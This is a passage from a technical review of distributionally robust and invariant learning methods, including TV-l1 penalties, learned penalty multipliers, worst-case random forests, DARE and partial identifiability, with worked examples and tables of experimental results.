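$$\min_\Phi\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)]+\max_\Psi\ \lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\big(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi)|]\big)^2\Big\}.$$

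The $\lambda$ network can be much larger than the model it regulates. In one image experiment, the feature extractor has about 11.2 million parameters, and each of the 32 units in the $\lambda$ network's first layer is connected to all of them, so that layer alone has about 358 million weights.

The paper calls a solution a semi-Nash equilibrium if $\Psi$ is a best reply to $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ minimises the objective when $\Psi$ can reply to each alternative. At a full Nash equilibrium, $\Phi$ would also be a best reply to a fixed $\Psi$. A semi-Nash equilibrium is thus an ordinary minimax solution in which the learner moves first. The paper proves that one exists if the functions are continuous and the parameter sets are closed and bounded.

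The inner maximisation does not produce the required $\lambda_\Phi$. The average gradient doesn't depend on $\Psi$, so wherever it is positive, the best choice of $\Psi$ is the one that makes $\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)$ largest. That maximum depends on the network's architecture and the limits on its parameters, and it gives no information about which classifier has the highest risk.

The paper's own assumptions rule out the correct multiplier in the counterexample. If $\lambda$ is continuous on a closed and bounded set, it has some upper bound $M$. At $\Phi=0.2/M$ the objective is at most

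$$-\frac{0.08}{M}+\frac{0.04}{M}=-\frac{0.04}{M},$$

while at $\Phi=0$ it is 0. So $\Phi=0$ is never the minimiser, however cleverly $\lambda$ varies with $\Phi$ below that bound.

Without a bound, the maximum is infinite whenever the average gradient is positive, so the learner must make the gradient exactly zero. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a constraint in this way, and Wang and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as one. The constraint here would be that the risk stays flat as $w$ changes. This gives the correct answer, $\Phi=0$, in the counterexample, but in the scaling example it gives $\phi=0$, with a risk of 1 instead of 0.36.

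Wang and colleagues train the model with a primal-dual algorithm, which alternates two steps. The learner moves $\Phi$ against the gradient of the objective, then the adversary moves $\Psi$ along it. They prove that the parameters converge if step $k$ has length $1/k^p$ with $p>1$, but the proof uses only the finite sum of these lengths. With $p=2$, the lengths add up to at most 1.645, so if $\Phi$ starts 5 units from the solution, it converges to a point at least 3.355 units away. The theorem therefore guarantees that the parameters converge, but not that they converge to a semi-Nash equilibrium. The plots of the paper's simulation come from runs with Adam, a standard optimiser that chooses its steps differently.

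### What the experiments measured

Both papers use the simulation in which $p_s$ controls how a spurious feature relates to the label. The data also contain an invariant feature, whose sign equals the label with a constant probability. $p_s$ takes one value in the first half of the training period and another in the second. The methods with known environments receive the two halves as separate groups, while ZIN and Minimax-TV-$\ell_1$ receive only the time of each example.

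In the hardest setting of their 2024 paper, Lai and Wang measured a worst-environment accuracy of 74.54% for Minimax-TV-$\ell_1$ and 67.45% for ZIN, both of which infer the environments. With known environments, IRM-TV-$\ell_1$ reached 70.77% and IRM reached 68.72%. In these results, the TV-$\ell_1$ penalty helped in both cases, and it helped more when the environments had to be inferred.

Wang and colleagues later ran the old and new methods ten times each on several tasks. The table shows the mean result in the worst test environment and the standard deviation over runs. Results are accuracies in per cent, except for house prices, where they are mean squared errors and lower is better.

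| Task | IRM | IRM-TV-$\ell_1$ | OOD-TV-IRM-$\ell_1$ | ZIN | Minimax-TV-$\ell_1$ | OOD-TV-Minimax-$\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 85.6 ± 2.9 | 86.2 ± 2.1 | 88.8 ± 1.7 | 73.4 ± 5.7 | 69.3 ± 9.7 | 78.1 ± 6.1 |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 74.6 ± 1.7 | 75.6 ± 1.7 | 60.3 ± 5.4 | 55.4 ± 3.0 | 61.8 ± 5.8 |
| Land cover | 64.3 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 2.1 | 66.4 ± 2.0 | 64.7 ± 2.3 | 65.5 ± 1.8 | 65.7 ± 1.5 |
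| Income | 80.5 ± 1.1 | 80.5 ± 0.8 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 79.6 ± 1.0 | 80.9 ± 0.8 |
| House prices | 0.638 ± 0.087 | 0.564 ± 0.062 | 0.476 ± 0.043 | 0.447 ± 0.055 | 0.474 ± 0.052 | 0.371 ± 0.055 |

The tasks involve different kinds of shift. In CelebA, the researchers made smiling correlate with gender. The land-cover models were trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on data from both inside and outside it. The income models were trained on two of four groups defined by race and sex and tested on all four. The house-price models were trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones.

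A learned $\lambda$ improved on the corresponding TV-$\ell_1$ method in every row. Some gains are too small to mean much, such as 0.2 points on land cover when the environments are unknown. Others are clearly larger than the variation between runs. For example, house-price error fell from 0.474 to 0.371, which is more than four standard errors if the runs are independent. So the new network may well be useful, even though its inner maximisation doesn't compute the multiplier the theory requires. It might help by choosing a better penalty strength than the fixed ones it was compared with.

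The case for TV-$\ell_1$ itself is weaker in this table than in the earlier paper. With unknown environments and no learned $\lambda$, it did worse than ZIN on four of the five tasks: the simulation, coloured digits (93.2% accuracy against 95.0%), and both parts of the NICO image benchmark.

The simulation results raise a further problem. Wang and colleagues say that the invariant feature's sign equals the label with probability 0.8 in both training and testing. An equal mix of the test environments with $p_s=0.999$ and $p_s=0.001$ makes the spurious feature independent of the label, so no predictor can be right more than 80% of the time on the mixture. Any predictor's accuracy is therefore at most 80% in at least one of the two environments. The same reasoning applies to the environments with $p_s=0.8$ and $p_s=0.2$, so the average accuracy over all four environments cannot exceed 80% either,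 apart from sampling error.

Yet the paper reports a worst accuracy of 88.8% and an average of 89.4% for its best method, and even IRM exceeds 85% on both measures. The description of the simulation and the reported results cannot both be right. A probability of 0.9 would make these accuracies possible. Either way, the two papers' simulation results are not comparable.

All these experiments compare penalties by the trained models' accuracy or error on new data. They don't test Condition 2a, because none of them constructs a classifier $w(e)$ for a test environment and compares its risk on fixed reference data with the model's risk in that environment. For house prices, such a test could use houses built in the 1940s as the reference data, construct one classifier for each later decade, and measure both risks for several feature extractors, including poor ones.

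## What do the training environments reveal about the worst case?

A test on later decades would also involve environments absent from the training data. Theorem 3.7 concerns the worst case over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, the set of all environments that can occur, but the data come from $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$. Rewriting the problem in terms of classifiers does not remove this mismatch, because the learner's $\Omega$ lacks the classifier for any environment missing from the training data.

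In the scaling example, the solution $\phi=0.8$ has a worst-case risk of 0.36 over the training environments $s=0.5$, 1 and 2. Its risk is at most 0.36 exactly when $s$ is between 0.5 and 2. For a new sensor with $s=1.5$, the risk is $(1.2-1)^2=0.04$, but for one with $s=3$, it is $(2.4-1)^2=1.96$. In the classifier formulation, an engineer can add the classifier 3 to $\Omega$ without collecting data from a sensor with $s=3$, but has to know that such sensors exist.

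With the two-point dataset, the environment $s=1.5$ has inputs 1.5 and −1.5. No training environment contains these inputs, so $s=1.5$ is not a mixture of the training environments. Its risk is bounded by the highest training risk only because the risk is convex in $s$. So we can learn about some unseen environments from the training environments, but only with an assumption about how the unseen environments are related to the training ones.

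### Must the training family contain every environment?

Lai and Wang consider this question for their total-variation objectives, with a penalty strength that may depend on $\Phi$. Their Theorem 3.11 gives a "minimum requirement" for carrying these objectives over from the training family to the full one:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}\in\mathscr{F}_{\text{train}}.$$

Here $\mathscr{F}_{\text{train}}$ consists of every set of training environments that has a probability. The full family must therefore be a measurable subset of the training family. Measurability can fail if too few sets have a probability. For instance, if we know only that every example came from one of ten hospitals, a group of three of those hospitals has no probability.

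The containment requirement is much more demanding. If a model must work in a new hospital, the training family must already include that hospital, which nearly removes the problem of generalizing to new hospitals.

Even then, the learner has to know which part of the training family can occur. In the proof, Lai and Wang average the risk and its gradient over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ only, using the training probabilities. The theorem's requirement is not sufficient, because this approach can fail when $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ has probability zero. Suppose the training family is every $s$ from 0.5 to 2 with a uniform distribution, but only 0.5, 1 and 2 can occur. These three values form a measurable set of probability zero, so both integrals are 0 for every $\phi$. The penalised objective is then 0 for any penalty strength, although the worst-case risk at $\phi=0.8$ is 0.36.

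Corollary 3.12 covers the case where the full family of environments has its own collection of measurable sets, $\mathscr{F}_{\text{all}}$. Lai and Wang give $\mathscr{F}_{\text{train}}\supseteq\mathscr{F}_{\text{all}}$ as a sufficient condition, which means that every set of environments with a probability in the full family also has one in training. They also expect the two probabilities to agree wherever both exist.

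The average risk depends on how often each environment occurs. If the three environments are equally likely in training, the average risk at $\phi=0.8$ is 0.253. If $s=2$ later makes up 80% of cases and the others 10% each, the average rises to 0.328. The worst-case risk is 0.36 with either set of frequencies, so minimising it directly requires the right list of environments but not their frequencies.

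### Enlarging the training family

Lai and Wang admit that containment may look impossible, and suggest enlarging the training family to its linear span, the set of all weighted sums of the training environments with any real weights. A model trained on grass and desert could then cover a landscape that is half of each, or perhaps even a forest, though Lai and Wang do not expect it to cover outer space.

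Averaging the environments' distributions with non-negative weights produces mixtures, which leave the worst-case risk unchanged, so we need negative weights to change it. REx, an earlier method that Lai and Wang discuss, extrapolates the training risks to combinations whose weights sum to 1 but may be negative. The distribution extrapolation of Yoshida and Slavakis builds on the same idea.

In the scaling example, we might hope to reach $s=3$ by giving $s=2$ a weight of 2 and $s=1$ a weight of −1. The combined risk is

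$$2(2\phi-1)^2-(\phi-1)^2=7\phi^2-6\phi+1,$$

while the risk at $s=3$ is $9\phi^2-6\phi+1$. At $\phi=0.8$ the first is 0.68 and the second is 1.96. At $\phi=3/7$ the combined risk is −2/7, and no real environment has a negative squared error.

Such combinations may still be useful in training if they lead to a good $\phi$. Suppose the adversary may use any weights that sum to 1 and are at least $-a$. With three environments, its best choice gives

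$$(1+3a)\max_sR(\phi,s)-a\sum_sR(\phi,s).$$

For $a$ below 2, this is lowest at $\phi=0.8$, the solution we already had. For $a$ above 2, it is lowest at $\phi=0$, where all the risks are equal. No value of $a$ gives $\phi=4/7$, which is the minimax solution when $s=3$ can occur. Subtracting the sum of the risks rewards the learner for making them equal, not for preparing for a larger multiplier.

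We could instead combine the multipliers themselves. The same weights then give exactly the right environment, since $2\times2-1=3$. This works because we know that environments differ by a multiplier and that multipliers can be extended beyond the observed range. We also need to limit the combinations, because the full linear span contains every real number, which would again force the learner to choose $\phi=0$.

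### Averages of regression functions

Freni and colleagues give conditions under which the training environments determine the worst case over a larger family of environments. In each environment $e$, the label is $f^e(X)$ plus noise with mean 0, where the regression function $f^e$ gives the average label at each input. The larger family contains every environment whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. They show in Proposition 6 that, for every predictor in the model class, the largest risk over this family equals the largest risk over the training environments. The assumptions depend on how one measures risk.

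| Risk | Same input distribution everywhere? | Same noise variance everywhere? | Must the model class contain the averages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explained variance, with its sign reversed | Yes | No | No |
| Regret | Yes | No | Yes |

The proof for regret shows where the assumptions enter. If the new regression function is $\sum_kq_kf^{e_k}$, the regret of a predictor $f$ is

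$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_kq_kf^{e_k}(X)-f(X)\Big)^2\Big].$$

With the input distribution fixed, this is a convex function of the weights $q_k$, so it is largest when all the weight is on one training environment. Squared error also includes the noise variance, which cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same everywhere.

In the regression example with coefficients 1 and 3 and no noise, the model $2x$ has a squared error and a regret of 1 in both training environments. In a new environment with $y=1.5x$, both fall to 0.25. If that environment also has noise of variance 5, the regret is still 0.25 but the squared error is 5.25. The regret guarantee still holds, but it only limits how much worse the model is than the best possible one in that environment, which may itself be poor.

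All three versions fail when the input distribution changes. If the new environment has $y=3x$ but $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=9$, the model's regret rises to 9. In the scaling example, the input distribution changes with $s$, so Proposition 6 does not apply. At $s=1.5$, the label is 2/3 of the input. The environment is safe because of Condition 2a and convexity in $w$, not because 2/3 lies between the training coefficients 0.5 and 2.

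Freni and colleagues also built a random forest that minimises the largest risk over the training environments. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their preferred version grows the trees in the usual way and then recalculates the constants to minimise that largest risk. The recalculation is a convex problem, so the method avoids the difficulties of training a neural network on a worst-case objective.

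In one simulation, three environments had different slopes for negative and positive inputs. The ordinary forest's largest squared error was 24.88 and its average was 12.82. The modified forest's largest error was 16.75, close to the lowest possible value of 16.58, and its average was 13.65. Further simulations used between two and eight environments with more complicated regression functions. When the environments shared an input distribution, the modified forest and magging (which averages separate models for each environment) had similar worst-case errors, well below the ordinary forest's. When the input distribution also varied, only the modified forest was consistently better. A neural network trained with group DRO did worst throughout, but that comparison changes the type of model as well as the training method.

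The test data in these simulations were new samples from the training environments. Freni and colleagues justify this with their result on mixtures. The simulations therefore show that the algorithm finds a good minimax solution, but they do not test it on any other kind of environment.

The experiment on California house prices uses 20,640 small areas from the 1990 census, with counties as environments. The 25 largest counties form five geographical groups, with four used for training and the fifth for testing. The table shows the largest squared error over the five held-out counties.

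| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Modified forest | Magging | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 |

The modified forest was better than the ordinary one in four groups, significantly so in three. Its largest gain, in group III, was about as big in relative terms as its loss in group II. In another test, with 200 random sets of five held-out counties, it beat the ordinary forest 126 times. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0001, which overstates the evidence because the 200 sets are drawn from the same 25 counties and so are not independent.

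Counties differ in their incomes and housing, so Proposition 6 does not guarantee any of these results. The results suggest that minimising the training worst case often helps in a new county but can also hurt.

### Adjusting for each environment

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) relate new environments to old ones differently. They first tested whether networks fail under distribution shift because of their features or their classifiers. They fine-tuned an image network (ResNet-50) on the training environments, froze its features, and then fitted a new linear classifier on data from both the training and test environments. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than with the best methods of the time, and usually about as high as when the whole network was trained with access to the test environment.

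This suggests that the features already contain most of the information needed in a new environment, which is encouraging for representing a shift by a classifier. But this result is much weaker than Condition 2a, because it shows only that a good classifier exists for one set of features.

The DARE method assumes that the features in environment $e$ are $x=A_e\epsilon$. The hidden variables $\epsilon$ determine the label in the same way in every environment, while the matrix $A_e$ and the mean of $\epsilon$ may change. DARE rescales and rotates each environment's features so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, then fits one linear predictor to all the adjusted data. It also requires that each training environment's mean features have no effect on the prediction.

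If the inputs in the scaling example have mean 0, this adjustment divides them by $s$. The predictor is then correct in every environment if we know the standard deviation of the inputs. For a new sensor with $s=3$, we can estimate the standard deviation from unlabelled readings, and the risk falls from 1.96 to nearly 0.

Without such readings, DARE has to estimate the adjustment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues use the average of the training adjustments. Here those are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the model multiplies every input by their average, 7/6. Its risk is 1.78 at $s=2$ and 6.25 at $s=3$, higher than the ordinary minimax solution's in both cases.

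Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE is minimax over a restricted set of test environments. The adversary may make any change in directions where the training means vary, but only limited changes in other directions. One restriction is that, in those other directions, the true coefficients combined with the guessed adjustment must do better than always predicting 0. In the scaling example, this means $s<12/7\approx1.71$, so the guarantee does not cover the training environment $s=2$.

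The value of the guarantee is also modest. Let $\beta^*$ be the true coefficients of the hidden variables, $\rho$ the largest allowed length of their mean, and $B$ a bound on how far errors in the adjustment can spill over into the directions where the means vary. If $B=0$, the worst-case excess risk of DARE is

$$(1+\rho^2)\,\|\beta^*\|^2.$$

A model that always predicts 0 has the same worst-case excess risk, so it is minimax too. If $B$ is positive, DARE's worst-case risk under the theorem can be higher than that of the zero prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DARE is still minimax. Any advantage DARE has must therefore come from shifts milder than the worst one allowed.

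Such milder shifts may be common in practice. When all methods used the same frozen features, DARE had the highest accuracy in all four test environments of Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects, by 1.5 to 2.2 points. In one environment of another benchmark, VLCS, it reached 62.5%, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training.

### When several explanations fit the training data

Both Proposition 6 and DARE restrict the new environments in advance. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do when the training data do not determine the worst-case risk.

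In this model, the inputs in environment $e$ are $X=A_e+\eta$ and the label is $Y=\beta^{*\top}X+\xi$. Only the shift $A_e$ changes between environments. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated because of a hidden cause. For instance, sicker patients may receive higher doses of a drug and also recover more slowly, so the observed relation between dose and recovery differs from the dose's effect $\beta^*$.

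Suppose we have one input and one training environment without a shift, where $X$ has variance 1, $Y$ has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The best predictor there is $Y\approx X$, but this does not tell us $\beta^*$. The data fit $\beta^*=1$ with uncorrelated noise, and they fit $\beta^*=0$ with all of the observed relation due to the hidden cause. If a test environment adds an independent shift with a mean square of up to 3, the worst-case risk of predicting $\beta X$ is

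$$(\beta-1)^2+1+3(\beta-\beta^*)^2.$$

The first two terms are the training risk. The last term depends on $\beta^*$, so two learners with the same data and the same list of possible shifts could still arrive at different worst cases.

Kostin and colleagues take a second maximum, over every set of true parameters consistent with the training data. In this example the data allow any real $\beta^*$, so this maximum is infinite unless we know more about $\beta^*$. If we know that $\beta^*$ is between 0 and 1, the best choice is $\beta=0.5$, which guarantees a risk of at most 2. The ordinary training solution, $\beta=1$, could have a risk of 4.

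Knowing $\beta^*$ would lower the worst-case risk we can guarantee. If $\beta^*$ is 1, the best predictor has a worst-case risk of 1. If it is 0, the best predictor is $\beta=0.25$, with a worst-case risk of 1.75. Without knowing $\beta^*$, we can only guarantee 2, because one predictor has to allow for both possibilities.

This second maximum has the same effect as making $\Omega$ too large. It gives a valid upper bound, but the learner also guards against environments that are possible only under a false explanation of the training data. Kostin and colleagues report that existing robust methods fall further behind the best achievable risk as a larger share of the test shift lies in directions unseen in training.

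### How many training environments are enough?

In the model of Kostin and colleagues, the answer depends on the directions in which the training environments vary. Compare an unshifted environment with one whose shift has covariance $\Sigma_e$. The noise contributes equally to both, so it cancels when we subtract the covariances between inputs and label:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_e(X,Y)-\mathrm{Cov}_0(X,Y)=\Sigma_e\beta^*.$$

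The same subtraction for the inputs alone gives $\Sigma_e$. If $\Sigma_e$ is invertible, we can solve for $\beta^*$, so one shifted environment is enough however many inputs there are. But if ten hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, the coefficients of all other inputs remain undetermined.

A shift in the mean reveals only one direction per environment. DARE uses the means to find the directions to ignore, so it may need many more environments. For this analysis, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that some directions never change and that the means vary randomly in $r$ others. With $r$ or more training environments, DARE almost surely finds the minimax predictor. With fewer, the training means leave at least one varying direction unrevealed.

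They show that fewer environments can still be useful if the means vary mostly in a few directions. Their bound on the remaining error depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance of the means divided by the largest variance in any direction. If the variances in five directions are 4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the effective rank is $5/4=1.25$, so the bound applies with two or more environments, whereas exact recovery takes five. For a given distribution of the means, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt E$, where $E$ is the number of environments.

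However, the bound also divides by the smallest gap between consecutive variances across all directions. If there are two or more directions in which the means never vary, their variances are all 0, so the smallest gap is 0 and the bound, as stated, is infinite.
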